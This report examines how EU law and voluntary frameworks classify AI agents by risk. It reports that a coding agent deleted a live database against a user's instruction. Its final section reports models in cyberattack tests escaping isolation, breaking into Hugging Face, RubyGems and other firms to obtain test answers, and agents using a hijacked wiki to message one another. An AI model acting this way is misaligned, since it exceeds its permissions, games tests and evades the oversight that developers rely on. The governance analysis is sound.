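# Classifying autonomous AI agents by risk, and whether the rules should be binding

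## What an AI agent is, what a risk tier is, and what makes a rule binding

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, uses tools and changes things outside itself with limited human involvement. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices, and individuals use them to order groceries and book flights. Governments have begun to sort these systems into classes by risk and to attach duties to each class. Some do this through laws that carry penalties and others through guidance that companies may ignore, and people disagree about which works better.

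The question became pressing in 2026 because agents had entered the mainstream, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), while the best-known AI statute, the European Union's AI Act, predates their spread. That year, China issued a policy on agents and a United States standards body started a programme on them, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Incidents that year during the testing of new models also raised the issue of danger before release.

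### From chatbot to agent

A customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked. A chatbot replies with the shop's refund policy and a link to the form. Its output is text, and the customer or an employee decides what happens next. An agent given the same message can look up the order, compare it with the policy, send the refund through the payment system, write to the customer and book a courier to collect the kettle. If the payment system rejects the refund, the agent can try store credit instead or pass the case to a person.

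*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five functions that set agents apart from other AI systems, and the kettle complaint involves all of them. The agent plans by breaking "resolve this complaint" into smaller tasks and putting them in order. It uses outside tools, here the order database and the payment system. It carries out the intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes something outside itself, here the shop's bank balance. It also adjusts to results, as it did when the refund was rejected. No programmer has written out the sequence in advance. A language model, the kind that powers chatbots, picks each step during the run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different paths. This is awkward for regulators, because a good result in one test does not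 establish what the agent will do in the next run.

Another difficulty is that an agent can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). The first person to notice a mistake by the refund agent may be the accountant at the end of the month.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model that directs its own process and tool use. Staufer and colleagues, who catalogued 30 products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could also handle general-purpose tasks. The general-purpose requirement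 suits a survey of the most influential products, but it would exclude an agent that only handles refunds, even though that agent moves real money every day. The five functions are therefore a better starting point for regulation. EU law has no category called "agent" and covers these systems through its broad definition of an AI system.

The software firm that develops the refund agent and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the shop that uses it in its own work is the deployer. These are EU terms, set out in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. One firm can hold both roles, and a private person who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Often a third firm makes the general-purpose AI model on which the agent runs, meaning a model that can do many different tasks. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied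 on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. When a refund goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, in the provider's software around it or in the shop's settings, and none of the three firms has full information about all of these.

### Risk, and three ways in which harm comes about

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. This definition appears in the EU's AI Act and in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by Bengio, Clare and colleagues that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments.

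Some invented figures show how likelihood and severity interact. If the refund agent wrongly pays out €30 in one case in a hundred, the expected loss is 30 cents a case. If a coding agent wipes a company's database once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of €5 million, the expected loss is €50 a task. That is more than 150 times as much, although the failure is a thousand times rarer. Multiplying is only one way to combine likelihood and severity, and a regulator may give an irreversible loss more weight than its expected value. Regulators also seldom have such figures. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and how severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, so the risk level of a class rests largely on judgement.

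Risk in this sense is a forecast about a kind of system, not a finding that anyone has done wrong. An employer may use a high-risk recruitment agent carefully, and a swindler may use a low-risk writing tool to defraud people. It helps to separate the forecast from the ways harm actually happens, because a different party is at fault in each.

One is inappropriate use, meaning harmful, unlawful or unsuitable use of an agent by the person or organisation that runs it. Fraud is a clear example. According to the World Internet Conference, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers use AI-generated voices to pose as senior officials and try to obtain account access or money. An agent could in principle also handle the calls, the follow-up messages and the transfer. A lender that buys the refund agent and sets it to decide who gets credit is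 also using it inappropriately if nobody designed or tested it for that job. Under EU law, providers are expected to anticipate predictable cases, called "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so the user is not always the only one to blame.

Inappropriate development means building, training or testing an agent in a way that creates danger, whether or not anyone ever releases it. For example, a company might train an agent to find security holes and test it on a machine with an open internet connection. During the test, the agent breaks into a stranger's server. A rule whose duties begin when a product reaches the market would not cover this, because the agent was never put on sale or given to an outside deployer.

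An agent can also malfunction in ordinary use, when everyone means well but the system does not work as its developer or user intended. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform responded by separating development databases from live ones, according to the World Internet Conference. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The machine lost money because the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. One could call this misuse because staff exploited the agent, but haggling with a shopkeeper is fairly ordinary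 behaviour, and a provider ought to expect it.

### Five criteria for sorting agents

A regulator who wants to sort agents by risk has to look at something observable. Five criteria recur.

| Criterion | What the regulator asks | Who is best placed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | What work does the agent do, and whose rights does it touch? | The provider for the planned use, the deployer for the actual one |
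| Autonomy | How much does the agent do before a person has to direct or approve it? | The provider and the deployer |
| Capability | What could the agent do if nothing held it back? | Whoever tests the model or the agent |
| Permissions | Which tools, data, accounts and money may it use? | Mostly the deployer |
| Training compute | How much calculation went into training the underlying model? | The model's developer |

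Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's position under EU law depends on the domain it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, because the great majority of agents share one basic design. An agent that ranks job applicants and an agent that drafts sales emails may run on the same model, but only the first can keep somebody from getting a job. Classifying agents by field of use works less well for a general assistant, which may do both.

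Autonomy is the degree to which an agent acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Several groups have proposed numbered scales for it, including Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), whose *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a designer may require a very capable agent to ask its user before every action, or let an agent that can use only a calculator run all day unsupervised. The calculator example suggests that autonomy alone is a weak indicator of possible harm.

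Capability covers the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them under given conditions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the oil company ExxonMobil, compares agents with employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval before they start. On this view, a capability test establishes the most an agent could do, and its organisation decides how much of that to allow.

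Permissions are the tools, data, accounts and money an agent's operator has allowed it to use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a related term, "action space", for everything the agent can reach. A refund agent limited to €50 per case can do far less damage than one with full access to the shop's bank account, even if the model, field and autonomy are the same. The risk also depends heavily on whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a version-controlled store, where a programmer can restore the earlier state, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Permissions are difficult to regulate because each operator sets them and can easily change them. A shop can raise the refund limit in an afternoon without telling the provider.

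A developer can count training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, before anyone uses the model, and the count does not depend on how anyone describes the product. EU law uses a training-compute threshold for general-purpose models. But compute describes the model, not the agent, and the World Internet Conference notes that risk depends on specialised abilities, tools and the way systems work together as well as on model size. Training compute may also be becoming a less useful measure. Bengio and colleagues find that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model calculate for longer when it answers, and training compute does not include that extra calculation.

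A post on the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* page suggests distinguishing agents by a combination of autonomy, adaptiveness, field and scale of impact.

### What a tier does

A risk tier is a class of systems that are subject to the same rules because lawmakers or regulators judge their risk to be similar. The tier determines who owes which duty. Once the refund agent has a tier, its provider knows whether it must test and document the product before sale, and the shop knows whether it must appoint someone to supervise the agent or only tell customers that they are dealing with a machine. *Risk levels*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the EU's general rule: the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation. It places customer-service chatbots among the many applications that face minimal duties or none. The highest EU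 tier consists of uses that the law bans.

Tiers are attractive mostly because they save work. No authority could examine every agent separately, and a firm needs to know its duties before it invests. But a tier treats different systems alike at its edges, and it relies on a system staying roughly as it was when it was classified. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that agents will, since they can adapt as they work.

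### From statute to pledge

A binding instrument is a law, regulation or treaty whose breach has legal consequences, such as a fine, an order to withdraw a product or a claim for damages. Soft law covers guidelines, codes, standards and pledges that set expectations but carry no legal penalties of their own. If a customer writes a voluntary standard into a contract, however, a court can enforce it as part of that contract.

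A statute is legally binding, but how much it binds in practice depends on whether an authority can detect a breach and act on it, and authorities often have limited means to do so. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling risk, permissions and deployment, or for reporting incidents and near misses.

A code can also be tied to a statute, in which case calling it "voluntary" is accurate but can mislead. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, is a set of measures that firms may choose to sign, and it gives detailed guidance on how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Those duties are binding, so a firm that doesn't sign must still meet them and show in some other way that it does.

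Official guidance is not backed by such a statutory duty, or is only loosely tied to one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reviews several documents on autonomous systems, including a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a model framework from Singapore and the New South Wales government's guidance on using agents. Guidance can be quicker to write and easier to revise than a statute.

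Company pledges come last. The most developed form is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most risk management in the field remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to make parts of it legally required. The company writes its own framework, decides whether it has complied, and can usually amend the framework.

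How finely a scheme classifies agents by risk is separate from how binding it is. A voluntary framework may define detailed risk tiers, while a statute may impose a single duty on every developer without classifying agents at all.

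## How the EU AI Act classifies agents by intended purpose

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent sold for ranking job applicants is in a different class from one sold for sorting holiday photos. The method comes from European product-safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product is safe for its purpose before selling it. Lawyers disagree about how well the method works for agents, which pick their own steps while they run.

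### Why an agent counts as an AI system

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no legal category for agents, which Nannini and colleagues consider a deliberate choice. Lawmakers wanted a definition that would outlast changes in technology, so Article 3(1) defines an AI system by what it does rather than how engineers build it. Under that article, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

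The online shop's refund agent fits this definition. It has enough autonomy even if an employee must approve each payment, because the definition covers "varying levels of autonomy". It may adapt by keeping notes on earlier complaints, and it influences a virtual environment whenever it moves money or cancels an order.

An agent that meets the definition falls under the Act, but that alone creates few duties. Most of the substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, and an agent is not necessarily high-risk. The agent's underlying model falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, which bind the model's developer.

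Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, had issued no guidance specific to agents. On 19 May 2026 the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which mention agentic systems in a few places. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to the Commission's help desk page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the public could comment on the draft until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption. No adopted version appears to have followed by early December.

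### From banned practices to no special duties

A provider who wants to know an agent's class starts with the strictest rule and works down.

Article 5 bans certain practices. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office regards the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities as "particularly relevant" to agents. A sales agent that wears down confused elderly customers would be an obvious candidate for these bans.

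The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to add the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For this one harm, providers are responsible for what a system can do as well as for its intended purpose. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system meant to make such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

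Article 6(1) sets out one way an agent that is not banned can be high-risk. The agent must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws must require a third-party assessment of the product. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data, provided its purpose meets the legal definition of a medical device.

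The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that finds the right page in a surgical robot's manual would probably not count as a safety component, but one whose failure could move the robot's arm would. Lawmakers also took AI in machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, which are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

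The other way to become high-risk matters more for office agents. Article 6(2) refers to Annex III, which lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

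Only the listed uses count, so an agent does not become high-risk merely because a school or a court buys it. The Commission can amend the list under conditions set by the Act.

Autonomy plays almost no part at this stage. The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it cannot change a system's purpose. A provider therefore cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human approval step. A recruitment agent that only suggests a shortlist is in the same class as one that sends rejections itself.

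Article 6(3) then exempts Annex III systems that do minor work, and meeting any one of four conditions is enough. The agent may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for. It may improve work a person has already finished, such as by polishing a text. It may look for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, without replacing the human assessment. Or it may do preparatory work, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need.

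An Annex III system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. This excludes many agents, since they are often bought to evaluate people.

The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before the agent goes on the market and register the agent in an EU database, although the 2026 amendment simplified the entry. National market surveillance authorities can check the judgement later. They can order corrections and penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules.

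Article 50 adds transparency duties for high-risk agents and many others. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system, so the refund agent has to make this clear to the shop's customers. Providers must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and disclosure rules cover deepfakes and emotion recognition. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported that the Commission had issued guidelines on them about two weeks earlier. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

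The Act sets no special duties for an agent that none of these rules cover. Its provider and any business that deploys it must still take some steps to help their staff understand AI, but since the amendment they no longer have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Data protection and other laws still apply.

### What the high-risk class requires

The provider of a recruitment agent must run a risk management process for the whole life of the product. It must check its data for quality and bias, write technical documentation, and make sure the agent keeps logs. It must also give employers instructions they can follow and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The agent has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its job. The provider needs a quality management system and must put the agent through a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements.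 After the sale, the provider must monitor the agent in use and report serious incidents.

Autonomy and permissions play little part in the classification, but the Act's requirements for high-risk systems address both. Article 14 requires human oversight to match the agent's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Permissions fall under the cybersecurity requirement. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on an agent's privileges should be enforced outside the language model. For example, an email agent that only needs to read messages should have an account that cannot send or delete them. Instructing the model not to delete anything is a weaker safeguard, because the model may fail to follow the instruction. Limiting privileges this way is sensible engineering for any agent, but the Act requires it only for those in the high-risk class.

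Under the amended Act, the AI Office alone enforces the duties for a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, except in some specially supervised sectors. National authorities oversee most other agents. A start-up that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model would therefore answer to a national authority, while a model developer selling its own recruitment agent would normally answer to the AI Office.

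### Where nine common kinds of agent fall

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories by the work they do and match each category to the laws that apply to it. The table includes only the matches to the AI Act.

| Kind of agent | Usual position under the AI Act | What would make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Transparency duties | Use in credit or insurance decisions |
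| Recruitment | High-risk | Annex III already lists this use |
| Coding | Transparency duties | No trigger named |
| Finance and accounting | No AI Act duty named | Assessing people's creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Transparency duties, including marking of content | No trigger named |
| Research | Transparency duties | Feeding its results into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | No AI Act duty named | Work on critical infrastructure |
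| Healthcare | High-risk | Product law covers it if it is a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Transparency duties | No trigger named |

Only recruitment and healthcare agents start out as high-risk, and the healthcare category is too broad. It includes scheduling, but an agent that only books appointments is unlikely to be a medical device.

The high-risk class can leave out the agents that could do the most damage. Coding agents can run programs, change databases and put software into service, and one deleted a company's live database in July 2025. Yet they are subject only to transparency duties, because Annex III mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights and access to services, and does not list writing software as a use. Other EU laws may fill part of the gap. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, can apply if the agent's code ends up in a digital product.

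An agent's classification can depend as much on whom it works for as on its task. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is not, because the job seeker controls it and it operates outside the employer's selection process.

### Assistants sold for every purpose

Many agents do not fit one row of the table. A general office assistant might both write code and compare CVs, and its provider cannot know in advance which customers will use it for which task. Nannini and colleagues described the provider's two options a month before the draft guidelines came out. The provider can exclude high-risk uses, both in its contracts and by technical means, or it can build the product to meet the strictest requirements it can foresee.

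Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents its assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the intended purpose and the assistant would be high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A capable general assistant could therefore be classified as high-risk if its provider says nothing about recruitment.

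A provider cannot exclude a use from an agent's intended purpose through its terms of service alone if its marketing promotes that use. For example, a provider has not excluded recruitment if its terms forbid it but its advertisement shows a personnel manager with a ranked list of applicants. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

The draft guidelines separate intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it, but then use foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes. The two passages can be reconciled if foreseeability matters only where the provider has failed to specify which uses are excluded, but a court might want the guidelines to say so explicitly.

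The passage on general-purpose systems also focuses on how the provider describes its product. It does not require the provider to block the excluded uses technically, so a well-drafted exclusion could keep an assistant out of the high-risk class even though it can still rank job applicants.

Under Article 25, a customer that ignores the exclusion takes on the provider's duties. A lender that buys a refund agent and uses it to decide who gets credit has changed the agent's purpose, so the lender becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must normally then help with documents and technical access. Under the 2026 amendment, it need not do so if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to the original provider, but the lender may have to document an agent whose workings it does not know, and that does not make loan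 applicants any safer.

### A recruitment pipeline split among five agents

The draft guidelines also deal with providers that divide a high-risk task into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose a software firm sells employers a package of five agents:

- An intake agent reads CVs and files them in a searchable database.
- A registry agent checks professional memberships and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
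- A matching agent scores each applicant against the job description.
- A calendar agent arranges interviews.
- A mail agent acknowledges each application.

If each agent is classified separately, only the matching agent is high-risk. The European Commission gives systems much like the other four as examples of exempt systems, because filing, checking a membership, finding a free hour and sending a receipt do not normally affect who gets the job.

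The intake agent loses its exemption when it is part of the package. The Commission would classify several AI systems as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. It extends this to "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The intake agent supplies the data for the scores, so it belongs to the high-risk system.

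The mail agent could stay outside the high-risk category, since the draft leaves room to exclude functions that are separable and do not feed into the decision. The calendar agent's classification depends on its settings. If it offers times to everyone the recruiter chose, it only handles logistics. If it fills ten interview slots from the top of the ranking and then stops, it helps decide who gets an interview.

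Now suppose the firm removes the matching agent and advertises a package without ranking. The intake agent tags CVs by years of experience, the registry agent marks missing memberships, and the calendar agent first invites applicants with long experience and a confirmed membership. No single agent ranks applicants, but together they produce a shortlist for the employer. Under the Commission's approach, this package is also high-risk, even if a recruiter approves every invitation.

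The draft is less clear in another paragraph, which can be read as denying the exemption to any component of an interconnected agentic system, even if the system as a whole has no high-risk purpose. That reading would contradict the narrower rule on linked actions, and the paragraph's cross-reference leads to an unrelated passage, so the wording may just be careless.

The other difficulty arises when an employer buys the agents from separate vendors and connects them itself. None of the vendors sold a shortlisting system, so the employer may have created one and become its provider under Article 25, possibly without realising it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible along the supply chain.

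### How many cases remain unclear

In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI classified more than 100 AI systems used in ordinary company functions under the proposed rules. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not settle the class of the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Much of the doubt concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The analysts chose the systems themselves, so the figures do not describe the market, and they offer little evidence about agents, which few companies used at the time.

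The legal position has become clearer since then. The draft guidelines give twenty practical examples for recruitment alone, of which nine are high-risk, six fall outside the listed use and five are exempt. The 2026 amendment defines a safety component more firmly, which should help with product safety.

Under the draft guidelines, many classifications still depend on whether an output "materially" influences a decision. The draft exempts converting a file or sorting degrees into standard categories, but not analysis that affects who reaches the next stage. An agent that reduces each CV to five lines for a busy recruiter does some of both, because the recruiter may never see what it leaves out. The guidelines would probably resolve many of the cases that appliedAI found unclear, but not cases like this one, and they are not yet final.

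### A fixed purpose and changing conduct

A more basic objection would remain even if every example were clear, because the provider decides the agent's intended purpose before selling it, whereas the agent's conduct takes shape afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system's boundaries can be drawn when it is deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided among parties with clear roles. They think these assumptions may hold for many conventional systems but become unreliable for agents.

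In one example, Claude ran an office vending machine. It lost money and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. The system's purpose was the same throughout, and nobody would have predicted this behavior from a description of that purpose.

Nannini and colleagues think a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider can use this inventory to work out which laws apply, whatever path the agent takes. They also propose linking each action to a business process and a type of decision. Before the agent acts, software could combine the risk attached to that action with live information, such as the model's confidence, to set the level of human oversight.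 The same type of decision might therefore need a person's approval only some of the time.

An inventory of tools works well for an agent that has only a few. A refund agent that can read orders, pay up to €50, send messages and book a courier may combine these tools in unexpected ways, but it can't use any others. Operators could probably confine most business agents this way if they made the effort. The inventory is much less informative for an agent that can run any code it writes or use a web browser. For example, "opens web pages" completely describes a browser agent's tool, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what the agent will do.

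Nannini and colleagues concede that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment. A provider that cannot tell what has changed cannot tell which kind of change it is. On this reading, the provider cannot lawfully sell such an agent for a high-risk use once the rules apply.

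The exception protects people only if the agent is already in the high-risk class. Suppose the provider of an email assistant has clearly excluded recruitment, and a user tells the assistant to clear the inbox. It sends rejections to three job applicants whose CVs looked weak. The provider did not intend this use, and the user did not obviously change the assistant's purpose, so it is hard to say that anyone became the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The applicants have still lost their chance of a job because of a machine's assessment. The objection is strongest in cases like this, and an inventory of actions would have recorded only that the assistant can send email.

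### Rules that start in December 2027

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I a year later. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Secondary sources disagree about when it was adopted, partly because the procedure had several steps. The official text dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

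The postponement covers the classification rules as well as the duties. So in December 2026 the provider of the recruitment package has to follow the bans, the transparency rules and the modest duty on staff knowledge, along with data protection law and other general laws. It does not yet have to carry out the Act's risk management or conformity assessment.

Lawmakers said the reason was that neither the national authorities nor the technical standards were ready. Harmonised standards turn broad requirements such as "robustness" into specifications that engineers can follow. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

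The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the others were still in development.

Nannini and colleagues describe seven main standards that depend on one another, so a single standard is of limited use. Quality management is the framework that connects them. A firm can now organise its compliance work by a published standard, but the standards for risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, where agents cause the most trouble, are still missing. The drafts do not treat agents separately, although Nannini and colleagues expect them to cover tool use and autonomous action within their general rules. But The Future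 Society, a policy organisation whose report they cite, concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

The delay also affects agents already on sale. A high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant rules apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, though systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so providers have a reason to launch before December 2027. How long the exemption lasts is harder to predict for an agent than for a lift, because providers update agents frequently, and a new underlying model or an added tool might count as a significant change.

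## The 2026 testing incidents and the EU's rules for general-purpose models

The postponement to December 2027 did not change the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act classifies these models by how much large-scale harm they could do, separately from the uses it lists in Article 6 and Annex III. Developers' duties for new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Twelve days before that date, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

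### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, found and stopped an AI agent that had got into its infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) then announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability and placed them in an environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped that environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

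GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, took part, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main driver was a research model used only internally. OpenAI never intended to release this prototype and deactivated it after the incident. The company and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

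OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model that was supposed to be solving a practice exercise gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the three models was again an internal research model that the company did not intend for general release.

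The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar problem in its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had treated them as part of the exercise.

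Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed two other incidents involving the company's agents. The researchers said that agents OpenAI was testing attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The organisation that runs RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days that month and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site but told AFP that they did so only to get internet access for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information, as The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports. In the other incident, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, writing about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another.

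All these events happened while companies or a government institute were training or testing models, so they raise the problem of inappropriate development. But the developers were not equally careless. OpenAI had tried to isolate its models before the Hugging Face incident, and the models found a way out that nobody had known about. Anthropic's models did not have to break out of anything. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, is more critical of OpenAI. It cites an investigation by safety experts, who found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication during testing in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the company had a warning two months before the Hugging Face incident.

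### How a model gets into the systemic-risk class

Among model developers, the AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose general-purpose models have systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication.

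A chip that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand such chips running together continuously would need less than twelve days. Few companies can afford this, which is partly why lawmakers chose that threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel has up to 60 independent experts, in office since June 2026, who can formally warn the AI Office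 of risks from particular models.

When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, it looks at how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use, as well as its size, training data and number of users, among other things. This is one of the few places where the Act's classifications take account of autonomy and tools, which hardly affect whether an agent is high-risk under Annex III. But the designation applies to the model, not to an agent built on it. If a shop's refund agent runs on a systemic-risk model, the extra duties fall on the model's developer, not the shop.

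OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies involved in the summer's incidents, all develop models of the most advanced kind, which probably meet the threshold. OpenAI also describes its internal prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on computing power would presumably treat the two alike. The legal difficulty is that only GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market.

### What developers of these models must do

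Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

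The required evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. The summer's incidents happened during tests of roughly this kind. They are a poor reason to test less, because a developer that never tests a model's ability to attack computers will not know what it is about to release. The Act's duties on cybersecurity and risk reduction are more relevant, because they could cover the test environment, but they are very general. The Act does not specify how well a developer must isolate a model or who must check the connection before a test begins.

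### A voluntary code for binding duties

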